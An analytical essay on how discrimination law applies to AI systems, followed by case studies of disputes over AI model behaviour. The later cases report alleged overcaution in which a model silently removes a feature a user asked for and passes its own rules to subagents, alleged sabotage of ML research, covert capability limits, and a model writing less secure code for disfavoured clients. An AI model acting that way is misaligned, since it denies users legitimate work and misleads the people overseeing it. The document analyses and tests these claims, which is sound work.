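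Under the 1991 text, a claimant has to show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer then has to show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the claimant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an alternative that would serve its needs with less disparity.

The four-fifths rule comes from federal agencies' 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Agencies generally treat an impact ratio (a group's selection rate divided by the highest group's) below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact, but the rule does not decide a case. A smaller gap can also be adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger gap may not be if it is based on small numbers. An employer with a ratio of 0.74, as in the verification example, can also win by proving business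 necessity.

The rule works poorly for refusals because the ratio depends on which outcome the auditor counts. If a model answers 98% of one group's requests and 90% of another's, the impact ratio is 0.92, which passes comfortably, even though the model refuses the second group five times as often. An auditor should report both rates and use the ratio only for decisions that resemble selection, such as shortlisting.

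### Finding a learned bias and keeping it

In Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney (1979), Helen Feeney challenged a state law that gave veterans preference for civil service jobs. Over 98% of the state's veterans were men, so legislators must have known whom the law would favour. The Supreme Court upheld the law, holding that discriminatory purpose requires a decision-maker to choose a course of action at least partly "because of", not merely "in spite of", its effect on a group. Feeney was a constitutional case, but courts have also used its definition of intent in cases under discrimination statutes.

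Suppose a developer discovers that its hiring model ranks older applicants lower than equally qualified younger ones. If it keeps the model because its clients want younger staff, it has acted because of the effect, which is disparate treatment. It would have acted in spite of the effect if it had kept the model because retraining was expensive.

A developer whose only aim was to save money can still be liable, because disparate impact does not require intent. Its records might show that it found a less discriminatory model and declined to use it. Under Feeney, courts may also infer discriminatory purpose from a plainly inevitable effect, although that inference is not proof.

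Feeney is harder to apply when a model reacts to the protected characteristic itself, because that case involved a neutral criterion, military service. Suppose a model gives lower scores to applications that say "I am a woman", and the developer learns this and does not correct it. A claimant could argue that the developer has adopted an explicit sex classification, as in Manhart, so its motive is irrelevant. The developer could reply that nobody chose this classification, whereas Los Angeles chose the one in Manhart. The Supreme Court has not decided which argument is right.

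### When a declaration helps in court

Los Angeles and Johnson Controls both had open written policies, so the claimants did not have to prove that a difference existed. Declaring a difference is therefore no defence when a protected characteristic triggers it, and the declaration can be evidence against whoever made it.

Replacing a protected characteristic with a close proxy does not make the difference lawful. The policy at Johnson Controls referred to women "capable of bearing children", and the Court treated this as a classification by sex. Justice Antonin Scalia similarly wrote in a 1993 case that "A tax on wearing yarmulkes is a tax on Jews." But a correlation alone does not make a criterion a proxy. In Hazen Paper Co. v. Biggins (1993), a company fired a 62-year-old shortly before his pension rights took effect. The Supreme Court held that years of service are distinct from age, even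 though the two tend to rise together, so firing him over the pension was not by itself age discrimination, though it would have been if the company had used pension status as a proxy for age.

A declaration is useful when the trigger is neutral. In many disparate-treatment cases, the employer gives a legitimate reason for its decision and the claimant tries to prove that the reason is a pretext. An explanation that first appears after the complaint looks like a pretext. The exploit-code entry would show that the developer restricted unverified accounts to stop attackers before anyone measured which nationalities the rule affected.

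In a disparate-impact case, the same entry could help the developer prove that the rule served a real need, and its spillover ceiling would show that the developer had tried to limit the harm. But if the developer exceeds that ceiling, it helps the claimant. A rule's neutral purpose does not justify a side effect that the purpose did not require, such as blocking one dialect more often than another.

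### Occupational qualifications and age limits

Title VII lets an employer use sex, religion or national origin, but not race, as a "bona fide occupational qualification" that the business reasonably needs. In Johnson Controls, the Court limited this exception to characteristics that affect a worker's ability to do the job's central tasks. Fertile women made batteries as well as anyone else, so the exception did not apply.

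Age limits that protect minors are much easier to defend. The federal Age Discrimination in Employment Act protects only people aged 40 and over. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers age only for applicants who are old enough to make a contract. California's Unruh Civil Rights Act forbids arbitrary discrimination by businesses, but the state's Supreme Court observed in 1985 that bars may exclude children because selling them alcohol is illegal. UK law on services does not protect under-18s from age discrimination.

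Treating adults differently by age is legally riskier than treating minors differently from adults. In Candelore v. Tinder (2018), a user sued because the dating app charged people aged 30 and over more for its premium service. Tinder argued that younger people have less money. A California appeals court held that this generalisation could not justify the price difference under the Unruh Act and allowed the case to proceed. A developer that gives teenagers a more cautious chatbot can point to laws and policies that protect minors, but one that gives everyone over 60 simpler answers would have to rely on a generalisation like Tinder's.

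### The risk in correcting for demographic gaps

If a developer corrects a racial gap by treating people differently by race, the correction can itself be disparate treatment. In 2003, 118 firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, took promotion exams. White candidates did much better than minority candidates, and the city discarded the results because it feared a disparate-impact lawsuit. In Ricci v. DeStefano (2009), the Supreme Court held that the city had discriminated against those who had earned promotion. An employer may discard results to avoid such a lawsuit only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. The Court said employers may still consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair chance.

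Later decisions have made adjustments by race riskier. In Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard (2023), the Supreme Court struck down race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. Though that ruling did not concern employment, it is now hard to argue that a racial preference is lawful because it is well meant. In Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services (2025), a heterosexual woman alleged that her employer had favoured gay colleagues. A lower court required extra evidence from her because she belonged to a majority group. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that requirement, so men and White applicants who sue over an adjustment must meet the same standard as everyone else.

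The legal risk depends on how the developer makes the correction. A 1991 amendment to Title VII bans adding points to one group's scores on a hiring test or giving that group a lower cutoff. Instructing a model in its system prompt to give minority applicants the benefit of the doubt is also an explicit classification. Changing what a model predicts is much safer. In the health-care algorithm, replacing cost with a measure of health narrowed the gap without making any patient's score depend on race. It is less clear whether an employer may choose one of two equally accurate models because it has a smaller racial gap. Ricci's remark about test design suggests that the employer may, if it chooses before scoring anyone.

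The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, withdrew its 1979 affirmative action guidelines with effect from 6 July 2026, according to Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026). Sullivan & Cromwell explain that the guidelines had allowed employers to take reasonable voluntary action after analysing their own workforce and finding adverse impact. Employers can also no longer defend themselves by showing that they relied on the guidelines in good faith.

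### What federal agencies have done since April 2025

On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aims to end disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) says the order directs agencies to deprioritise enforcing laws that include such liability, review pending cases that rely on it, and repeal or amend the related rules under Title VI, the law against racial discrimination in federally funded programmes. The text in Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* says equality under the law means judging each person individually and not as a member of a racial or other group. This closely resembles the reasoning in Manhart, although that decision cited Griggs with approval.

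An executive order can change who enforces a statute but cannot repeal it. On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department announced an opinion that the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines are unconstitutional because they push employers to discriminate by race. Under the opinion, an employer need only show that a hiring practice is "reasonable, useful, or helps serve a valid business purpose", and a claimant must always identify an equally effective alternative with less disparity. Under the 1991 statute, a claimant needs such an alternative to win only if the employer has proved business necessity.

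Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* stresses that the opinion binds only the EEOC, is neither a judgment nor legislation, and does not stop workers from bringing these claims. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, makes a similar point about AI in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*. Burrows thinks the main legal question about any screening tool is still whether it measures what the job requires.

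The four-fifths rule may soon lose its official source. The EEOC plans to rescind its interpretive parts of the Uniform Guidelines, and the National Law Review reports that the government's agenda projected final action in November 2026, taking effect in January 2027. The EEOC has sent the proposal to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. OPM, the federal personnel office, has already removed references to the guidelines from its own rules. Courts could still compare selection rates, because the 1991 statute does not mention the four-fifths rule.

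Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that some employers now wonder whether to keep testing their hiring tools. An employer that stops would create fewer unfavorable records, but stopping would be risky because applicants can still sue and the employer would have no evidence of its own to answer them.

The retreat matters more for hospitals and schools. In Alexander v. Sandoval (2001), the Supreme Court held that individuals cannot sue to enforce Title VI's disparate-impact rules, which left enforcement to the agencies. The agencies are now abandoning those rules. The Transportation Department announced in June 2026 that it was rescinding its version (Claims Journal, *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation*, 2026), and the Education Department followed in July (ABC News, *Education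 Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026). KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes a final rule from the health department. If a hospital adopted something like the 2019 health-care algorithm today, Black patients would have difficulty challenging its use under Title VI, because the manufacturer chose cost as the target without intending the racial gap.

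### Lending and housing

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination in lending, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implements it through Regulation B. Since 1977 the regulation had recognised an "effects test", the lending equivalent of disparate impact. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) describes a final rule that effectively eliminates the test. The rule also narrows the ban on discouraging applicants to focus on statements of intent to discriminate. It restricts special-purpose credit programmes, which lenders use to reach underserved groups, by barring for-profit lenders from defining the group by certain protected characteristics.

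The rule took effect on 21 July 2026, but Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* warns that courts may not accept the CFPB's reading of the statute. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* argues that this reading contradicts 50 years of consistent authority from Congress, courts and regulators. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Act covers disparate impact.

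Home loans also fall under the Fair Housing Act, and the Supreme Court recognised disparate-impact claims under that Act in 2015. A mortgage lender could therefore satisfy the new Regulation B and still lose a housing case over the same model. The Act can also apply to software suppliers. In 2023 a federal court in Massachusetts let renters sue SafeRent, a tenant-screening company. They alleged that its scores disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants with housing vouchers. SafeRent later settled.

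| Area | Main federal law | Claims over effects without intent, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Title VII; Age Discrimination in Employment Act; Americans with Disabilities Act | Available to individuals; federal agencies have largely stopped bringing them; age claims by job applicants in dispute |
| Lending | Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Removed from Regulation B; the Supreme Court has not ruled on the statute |
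| Housing, including home loans | Fair Housing Act | Recognised by the Supreme Court in 2015 |
| Federally funded services | Title VI | No private lawsuits since 2001; several agencies have withdrawn their rules |

### Mobley v. Workday

The leading case on AI hiring tools concerns whether a supplier is liable for its customers' decisions. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in February 2023 after many employers using its screening tools rejected him. Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) notes that Mobley does not allege that Workday was his employer or prospective employer. He argues that Workday acted as the employers' agent because they had delegated part of the hiring decision to its software. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed the case to proceed on that theory.

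*Help Wanted, Screened by Algorithms* explains that the judge in the Workday case dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination but accepted the disparate-impact claim. The ruling shows how much a case about alleged learned bias can depend on disparate-impact theory. In May 2025 she provisionally certified a nationwide group of applicants aged 40 and over, which may include millions of people. According to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, Workday can still try to show that the applicants' situations differ too much for a single case.

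Workday has since challenged the age claim itself. HR Dive reports that in January 2026 the company argued that the Age Discrimination in Employment Act does not protect job applicants from disparate impact. Two federal appeals courts agree. The California district court hearing the case reached the opposite conclusion in 2017, but Workday contends that this ruling was undermined by a 2024 Supreme Court decision that ended judges' deference to agencies' readings of statutes. If Workday wins, some claims may still be possible under state law. People of Color in Tech's *California Judge Allows Discrimination Claims To Proceed* (2026) reports that Lin allowed claims under California law over conduct at Workday's headquarters in the state, despite the company's objection that many of the applicants and jobs were outside California.

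The agency theory fits a company that sells a screening service better than one that sells access to a general model. An employer that pastes CVs into a chatbot has arguably delegated nothing to the chatbot's developer. The employer can be liable either way. In Arizona v. Norris, the U.S. Supreme Court (1983) held a state responsible for pension plans written by outside companies. The state let its employees choose among the plans, but all of them paid women less each month than men.

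### Colorado, California, Illinois and New York City

Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have required companies to take care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, but the state replaced it before it took effect. The new law, which Governor Jared Polis signed on 14 May 2026, drops that duty, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026), it creates transparency, documentation and consumer rights requirements for automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions about people. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by x.AI delays it. The state's attorney general must finish writing the detailed rules before that date, according to Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026). Colorado's general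 discrimination laws still apply.

California, by contrast, has had regulations in force since October 2025 confirming that the ban on employment discrimination in its Fair Employment and Housing Act covers automated decision systems, including their unintended effects. The regulations define a proxy as a characteristic closely correlated with a protected one, a looser standard than the near-identity in Johnson Controls. Courts can also consider whether an employer tested for bias, how recent and thorough the testing was, and how the employer responded to the results. Employers in California therefore have a legal reason to audit their systems well and act on what they find.

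Since 1 January 2026, Illinois has banned employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect and required them to tell workers when they use AI for employment decisions. The law also forbids employers to use zip codes as a proxy for protected groups, so a declared rule based on neighbourhood could be unlawful there.

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, requires an independent bias audit of certain hiring tools in the year before an employer uses them. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of these, and the employer publishes a summary. The law sets no minimum ratio and does not cover age or disability. Because the city's own rules define the ratio, the calculation will still be required whatever the EEOC does with the Uniform Guidelines.

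These laws could face a federal challenge. The April 2025 order directs the attorney general to consider whether federal authority overrides state rules on disparate impact, according to the National Association of Realtors' *Executive Order Targets Disparate Impact Liability*.

### Direct and indirect discrimination in Europe

EU and UK law draw a similar line but place less weight on intent. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic. It is unlawful unless one of a limited set of exceptions applies, or the characteristic is age and the difference in treatment is proportionate. Indirect discrimination means applying a neutral rule that puts a group at a particular disadvantage. The rule is lawful if it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim.

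In James v Eastleigh Borough Council (1990), a council let people swim free once they reached pensionable age, then 60 for women and 65 for men. Mr James, who was 61, had to pay 75p, while his wife, also 61, got in free. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held that the council had directly discriminated by sex, because Mr James would have got in free had he been a woman. The council's aim of helping pensioners made no difference. The EU's Court of Justice reached a result like Manhart's in the Test-Achats case of 2011, when it ended an exemption that let insurers charge men and women different premiums.

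Jeremias Adams-Prassl, Reuben Binns and Aislinn Kelly-Lyth argue in *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2023) that algorithmic bias can be direct discrimination, although many lawyers assume it is indirect because developers rarely tell a model to use race or sex. In their view, a model discriminates directly if it relies on a criterion inseparable from a protected characteristic, as pensionable age was from sex. A CV screener that learned to mark down graduates of women's colleges might meet this test, since only women would lose marks. They add that courts already find direct discrimination where a protected characteristic unconsciously influenced a person's decision, and that a model's developer should not escape liability merely because the influence runs through software.

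If this argument is right, a company that uses such a model could not defend it by pointing to its accuracy or to a legitimate business aim. But the argument may cover fewer systems than it seems to. Most models combine many weak correlates of sex or race, none of which is inseparable from either, and courts would probably treat the use of these models as indirect discrimination. It is also unclear what would count as a model's unconscious reason. The case is strongest for a chatbot that infers a user's sex or ethnicity from the conversation and answers differently because of it. Paired prompts could show this, and the developer's lack of intent would not be a defense. In the United States, the same developer could at least argue that it had never chosen the classification.

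The EU's AI Act adds duties for developers and users of high-risk systems, and developers must check training data for bias. An amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026 delayed these duties, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. For stand-alone systems used in areas such as employment, education and credit assessment, the National Law Review gives the new date as 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, confirms the new date. High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, has until 2028.

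The delay does not suspend the EU's equality laws, so a biased hiring model can already be unlawful. The amendment may also make bias easier to find because, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), it extends the legal basis on which companies may process personal data to detect bias. This could help auditors who need to know users' ethnicity or health to compare groups.

### Ordinary chatbot answers

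Most differences that auditors measure in chatbots do not involve a job, a loan or a home. When GPT-3.5 refused to argue a conservative position for a liberal user, no US federal statute clearly applied. The main federal civil rights laws do not treat political opinion as a protected characteristic. Title II of the Civil Rights Act bans discrimination by race, colour, religion and national origin, but only in places such as hotels, restaurants and theatres, and a chatbot is not obviously such a place.

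Other statutes might apply to some chatbots. Section 1981, a federal law dating from 1866, forbids racial discrimination in making and performing contracts, so a paying subscriber who got worse service because of race might have a claim. The subscriber would have to prove purposeful discrimination, which rules out most learned bias. California's Unruh Act covers businesses of every kind and has been applied to Tinder, but it too generally requires intent. Whether an auditor reported a gap as "deliberate but undeclared" or "learned" could therefore matter a great deal under both laws.

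Developers could also argue that a chatbot's answers are speech. In 303 Creative v. Elenis (2023), the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not use its antidiscrimination law to make a web designer create wedding websites for same-sex couples. It is an open question how far that reasoning protects automatically generated answers, which no person at the company chose or read.

The UK's Equality Act is easier to apply because it covers services to the public whether or not users pay for them. EU law also bars discrimination by race and sex in many services. A British user who got a less complete answer after mentioning her sex could plausibly claim direct discrimination, but she would still have to show that the answer was worse and that her sex was the reason. A single conversation can't show this, because the model might have answered differently if she had asked again.

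## Cases in which designed and learned behaviour were confused

Public disputes about how an AI model treats people rarely involve a paired test. Users post screenshots, the developer posts an explanation, and people who have seen neither the training records nor the classifier argue about the developer's motive. In each of the five cases below, one field in a declaration or a fairly inexpensive experiment would have shortened the dispute.

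### Claude Fable 5, June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Unlike the model's safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, its limit on help with frontier AI development took effect without notifying users. Fable answered as usual, with no sign that Anthropic had deliberately weakened the answer. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that the backlash began within hours and centred on a paragraph in the model's 319-page system card.

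Anthropic's examples of this work in the original *System Card* were pretraining pipelines, infrastructure for training across many machines, and the design of AI chips. Breunig (2026), in *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage*, quotes the methods: editing the prompt, applying steering vectors, and "parameter-efficient fine-tuning", which changes a model's behaviour by training a small number of weights. Anthropic also wrote that the safeguards "will not be visible to the user".

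This declaration was better than most. It stated the limit's trigger and purpose, disclosed that there was no notice, and estimated that the limit affected about 0.03% of traffic and, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Restricts Claude Fable 5 on Frontier AI Development Tasks*, fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Together, these estimates suggest that the limit was concentrated on a few customers. If every organisation sent the same amount of traffic, the limit would have affected at least 30% of requests from the organisations it reached (0.03 divided by 0.1). AI developers probably send more traffic than average, which would lower that share, but they would still have met the limit far more often than the 0.03% figure suggests.

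Anthropic had separate reasons for imposing the limit and for hiding it. In its *System Card* (2026), as revised on 11 June, Anthropic explains that it feared speeding up other developers, who might build equally risky systems "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards", but was unsure how severe this risk was. Its terms already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but a ban does little to stop the customers most willing to break it.

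Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes a statement explaining why the safeguard was hidden. Attackers can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic could target a hidden safeguard more narrowly and launch it quickly with very few false positives. This argument was partly about the launch date, since Anthropic could have waited until a visible safeguard was ready.

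The critics Goldman quotes had different objections. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, was appalled at losing access to the best models "in an under the table fashion". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic would go on using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else. A visible notice addresses Lambert's complaint about secrecy, but it doesn't address Howard's complaint about power. Willison welcomed the notice but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the whole category of refusals.

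Behnam Neyshabur, who once co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, suggested that Fable would go "a bit dumb" when someone used AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease. Anthropic's examples included neither disease research nor AI for medicine, and according to the revised card, the classifiers should not affect the vast majority of AI research. But because the safeguard was hidden, a cancer researcher who got a poor answer could not check whether the safeguard had caused it.

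Anthropic apologised on 10 June and said it had made "the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests would now fall back visibly to Claude Opus 4.8, and the API would return a reason for each refusal. The company warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. Nobody outside the company published a measurement of the hidden limit while it was active, so an auditor could have confirmed that Anthropic had declared the limit, but not that it worked as described.

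The declaration's version also mattered, because copies of the old paragraph kept circulating even though Anthropic had recorded the change in the card's changelog. On 27 November, more than five months after the change, EconoTimes described the hidden controls in the present tense, as if they were still in force.

The confusion persisted even when fallbacks were visible. In July, after a US export ban had temporarily taken Fable 5 off the market, users became convinced that the model was less intelligent than before. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) recounts that an outside benchmarking company needed a day to find the cause. The weights were the same, but a classifier was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. Anyone who had recorded which model answered each request could have ruled out a change in Fable itself.

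### Claude, November 2026

The next dispute was about a limit inside the model. Anthropic published its announcement, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), on 9 November. In a passage that Breunig quotes, the company disclosed that during training it had limited the model's progress in the research skills most likely to accelerate AI development. Fable 5.2 performs "at about the level of Opus 5.5" in areas such as improving the architecture of language models and optimising kernels, the small programs that run calculations on AI chips.

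Anthropic also said that the training changes did not affect agentic coding, hardware development or traditional machine-learning research, and that it does not alter these abilities while the model is serving users. The announcement refers to section 1.5 of the Fable 5.2 system card, which covers visible fallbacks to Opus 5 for a small set of topics, including kernels for certain unusual chips.

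The complaints began on 24 November. Pietro Schirano, a startup founder and former Anthropic contractor, wrote on X that Claude models would try to sabotage machine-learning research "at every stage". A developer known as Astropulse then compared a model that Claude had supervised for 24,000 training steps with one that Google's Gemini Neon had trained for 4,000. Cornelißen (2026), in *Claude als Saboteur?*, adds that Astropulse had Gemini audit other projects, and that Gemini reported "active decisions" to slow down Astropulse's tools.

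The third complaint came from Jake Kozloski, who runs the dating company Keeper. He wrote that Claude had "silently added rules to ignore users' explicit skin-tone preferences" in Keeper's attraction model and had intentionally sabotaged a model for estimating IQ. Pearl (2026), in *One AI Company’s ‘Overcaution’ Seems to Be Many Users’ ‘Sabotage’*, describes the logs that Kozloski posted. If Kozloski's account of them is accurate, Claude agreed to add the racial preference, then removed it without reporting the removal.

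Edwin Wee Arbus, a spokesperson for Anthropic, replied that the company had not trained Claude to sabotage work. He said some reports looked like "overcaution", in which Claude "gets overly attached to rules it makes for itself" during long tasks. He added that this also happened with Opus 5.5, which did not have the training changes, and that some critics were sharing screenshots of the outdated June system card. He acknowledged the training limit on AI research, but distinguished a less capable model from one that works against its user.

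The argument ran several claims together, and they differ in how well the evidence supports them.

| Claim | Declared before the complaints? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 is no better than Opus 5.5 at kernels and model architecture | Yes, on 9 November | Anthropic's own statement |
| A hidden safeguard weakens answers about AI research | Yes for Fable 5 in June, but withdrawn within days | None published for Fable 5.2; Anthropic denies it |
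| Claude sabotages ordinary machine-learning work | No; Anthropic declared this work unaffected | Screenshots and comparisons of individual projects |
| Claude dropped Keeper's skin-tone preferences without reporting it | No | One company's logs, with the cause unresolved |

The evidence of sabotage was weak. Astropulse compared two models that made many different choices on one project, and used one of them as a judge. Schirano reported that Claude admitted to "a mistake", but a model's confession proves little about its motives. Breunig suggests testing this by pretending to be angry after a model has done good work, because it will apologise for that too. He had not seen anyone release full records of a session or an experiment that others could repeat.

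*Does Task Framing Change How Claude Code Works?* (2026), a preliminary study that appeared on Xinya Du's website within days, kept the model and the tasks the same and changed only the introduction. The first version gave Claude only the task. The second added that its code would become training data for a new model, and the third added that no human would review the result. If Claude sabotages rival AI development, its work should get worse from the first version to the third.

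*Claude-Sabotage* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports 295 sessions with Opus 5.5. One task was to write kernels that ran faster than a standard library's. In a first run covering eight model architectures, Claude's success rate fell from 0.92 with the plain task to 0.69 with the full introduction, which someone who stopped there would have reported as a serious problem. In a larger run with 36 architectures, the relative gap was 7%, with an interval from 25% worse to 11% better.

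The other task was to repair a planted bug in the code for training a small language model. Claude found the right fix in all 81 sessions, but took an average of 5.7 turns with the full introduction and 4.8 without it. The extra effort is hard to reconcile with Claude holding back. It may have been checking its work more carefully, but the study did not establish the cause. Extra effort can also look like failure. In the first kernel run, 39% of sessions with the full introduction exceeded the 20-minute limit, compared with 5% of plain sessions. Seven of the interrupted sessions had saved a kernel, and five of those kernels passed the test.

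The study could not settle the dispute, because it did not test Fable 5.2. It also had no control version in which nobody would review a task unrelated to AI, so the extra steps might be a response to the lack of review and have nothing to do with AI development. Comments in the test script for the first kernel run revealed the purpose of the study. They were the same in every version, but could have affected Claude differently depending on the introduction.

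The declared limit can also be tested, but not by comparing Fable with Mythos, because a limit introduced in training affects both tiers. An auditor can instead give Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 the same kernel tasks and use an equivalence test to check whether they perform about equally. Breunig notes that benchmarks of AI development rank Fable 5.2 below GLM-5.3, a Chinese model. This fits the declared limit but doesn't confirm it, because Anthropic made no prediction about GLM.

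Verifying that ordinary machine-learning research is unaffected is much harder. The proper comparison is with the model Anthropic would have trained without the limit, and that model may not exist. A rough substitute is to check whether Fable improved as much from version 5.1 to 5.2 on ordinary machine-learning tasks as on other coding. Cornelißen also points out that the boundary between frontier development and ordinary machine learning is blurred, so some users may have run into the declared limit in work they considered ordinary. A list of tasks on each side of the boundary would have helped those users more than the denial did.

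Some of what users saw may have been a weakness in the models rather than a limit or sabotage. Kowalski (2026), in *Anthropic Denies Claude Sabotages Work*, reports from the system card that Mythos 5.2 quit without running an experiment in 63% of research tests. A user would find it hard to tell a model that gives up early from one that is sabotaging the project. In Breunig's own research, Claude would respond to an offhand remark by changing many variables before the next run without telling him. He had similar trouble with GPT, GLM and even models with their guardrails removed, which suggests a weakness common to agents rather than a rule set by Anthropic.

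Keeper's complaint is the most interesting for an auditor, because there may have been a real difference. Kozloski believed that the logs showed Claude inventing its own moral rules and passing them on through subordinate agents, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic否认Claude受过破坏工作训练* (2026), a Chinese account of TechCrunch's reporting. Anthropic's explanation, overcaution, explains why Claude held on to a rule but not why the rule was about skin colour. Claude may have kept following a rule it happened to write, or it may be wary of sorting people by race however long the task is. An auditor could tell these apart by asking Claude to build the same matching feature for height and for skin tone, in short and long sessions.

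| Explanation | Height, short session | Skin tone, short session | Height, long session | Skin tone, long session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attachment to its own rules | Kept | Kept | Often dropped | Often dropped |
| Caution about race | Kept | Often dropped | Kept | Often dropped |
| Caution about race that builds up over a long task | Kept | Kept | Kept | Often dropped |

If either of the last two patterns appeared, the auditor would also have to ask whether Anthropic had taught Claude to be cautious about race in such products. Training instructions from before November could show this. The auditor should separately count how often Claude disclosed the change, since a developer might want a model to refuse such a request without ever wanting it to accept the request and then quietly undo the work. Until someone runs such a test, the cause of Keeper's problem is "undetermined". The broader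 allegation of sabotage can't be classified even that way, because nobody has yet shown a difference to classify.

The two sides also meant different things by "sabotage". Pearl summarises Anthropic's position as being that sabotage requires intent, and that without a scheme the behaviour is only overcaution. Tim Sweeney, the head of Epic Games, considers it sabotage whenever a company silently degrades a model on tasks that compete with its own business, and regards open refusals as a different matter. By his standard the June limit qualifies, but the limit in Fable 5.2 probably doesn't, because Anthropic announced it. The June episode still explains much of the suspicion in November, because Anthropic was denying that it secretly weakened answers only five months after it had done so. Forethought's proposed system spec would have given users a dated commitment to check that denial against.

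### DeepSeek-R1, November 2025

CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code for a client in Tibet and often refused to write any for Falun Gong. Unlike Anthropic, which had made declarations that people could argue about, DeepSeek had published no rule about whom its model should help write secure software.

A programmer would have noticed the refusals but might have missed the flaws. In one of CrowdStrike's examples, R1 built a working app for members of a Uyghur community, but the app didn't properly check who was logged in. When CrowdStrike asked for a similar service for a football fan club, the code's flaws were less severe.

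The Washington Post reported earlier results from CrowdStrike in September 2025, along with three possible explanations. DeepSeek might have been following a government policy of sabotage, the training data might have contained worse code from places like Tibet, or the model might have produced worse code by itself after associating a client with rebellion. In its November report, CrowdStrike favoured the third explanation, as an accidental effect of political training. Chinese regulations require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", so the political training was probably deliberate, but the regulations contain no instruction to write insecure software.

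The September figures are hard to explain by politics alone. R1's code for industrial control systems had flaws in 22.8% of cases when the request named no group, and in 42.1% when the client was the Islamic State. Most developers anywhere would want a model to be wary of that client, so R1 may react to disreputable clients in general. The figures also suggest that control systems are difficult whoever the client is. CrowdStrike's baseline rate was 19%, and its rate for a control system in Tibet was 27.2%. If the September and November tests are comparable, Tibet accounts for only about 4 of the 8 percentage points between those rates, and the type of system accounts for the rest.

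The right comparison is therefore between code for identical control systems in different places. An auditor could choose Tibet, a large European city, and another remote region that is politically uncontroversial. Poor training data should lower the quality of code for both remote places, while a political association should lower it only for Tibet. Adding the Islamic State and a criminal gang with no political importance in China would show whether R1 reacts to bad reputations more generally.

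Outsiders could test R1 more thoroughly than most commercial models because DeepSeek published the weights of both R1 and V3-Base, the pretrained model from which it made R1. Without the company's help, an auditor could have both models complete unfinished programs that name the client in a comment at the top, then compare the results. If the gap appeared only in R1, the political-training explanation would become more likely, but this would still not show that anyone had wanted the flaws.

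Later tests, such as Anthropic's suppression of a political feature in Qwen, have explained more about Chinese models' refusals than about the insecure code. Running CrowdStrike's coding tasks on R1 with a similar feature suppressed would show whether the refusals and the flaws share a mechanism. If the code for Tibet became as secure as the code for other places, that would support CrowdStrike's guess. It would not reveal DeepSeek's intentions, so the finding on intent stays "undetermined" unless DeepSeek opens its records.

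### Grok, 2025

People could often identify the instruction behind a behaviour of xAI's chatbot Grok, but they disputed whose instruction it was. In February 2025, users found a line in Grok's system prompt telling it to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, said that an employee had added the line without asking anyone, thinking it would help. The company removed it.

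On 14 May, Grok began replying to unrelated posts on X with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said somebody had made an "unauthorized modification" to the system prompt at about 3:15 that morning, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. It said the change had bypassed its review process and violated its policies, but it never publicly named the person. Some users doubted that the change was unauthorised, because Musk, who founded xAI, had made similar claims about South Africa.

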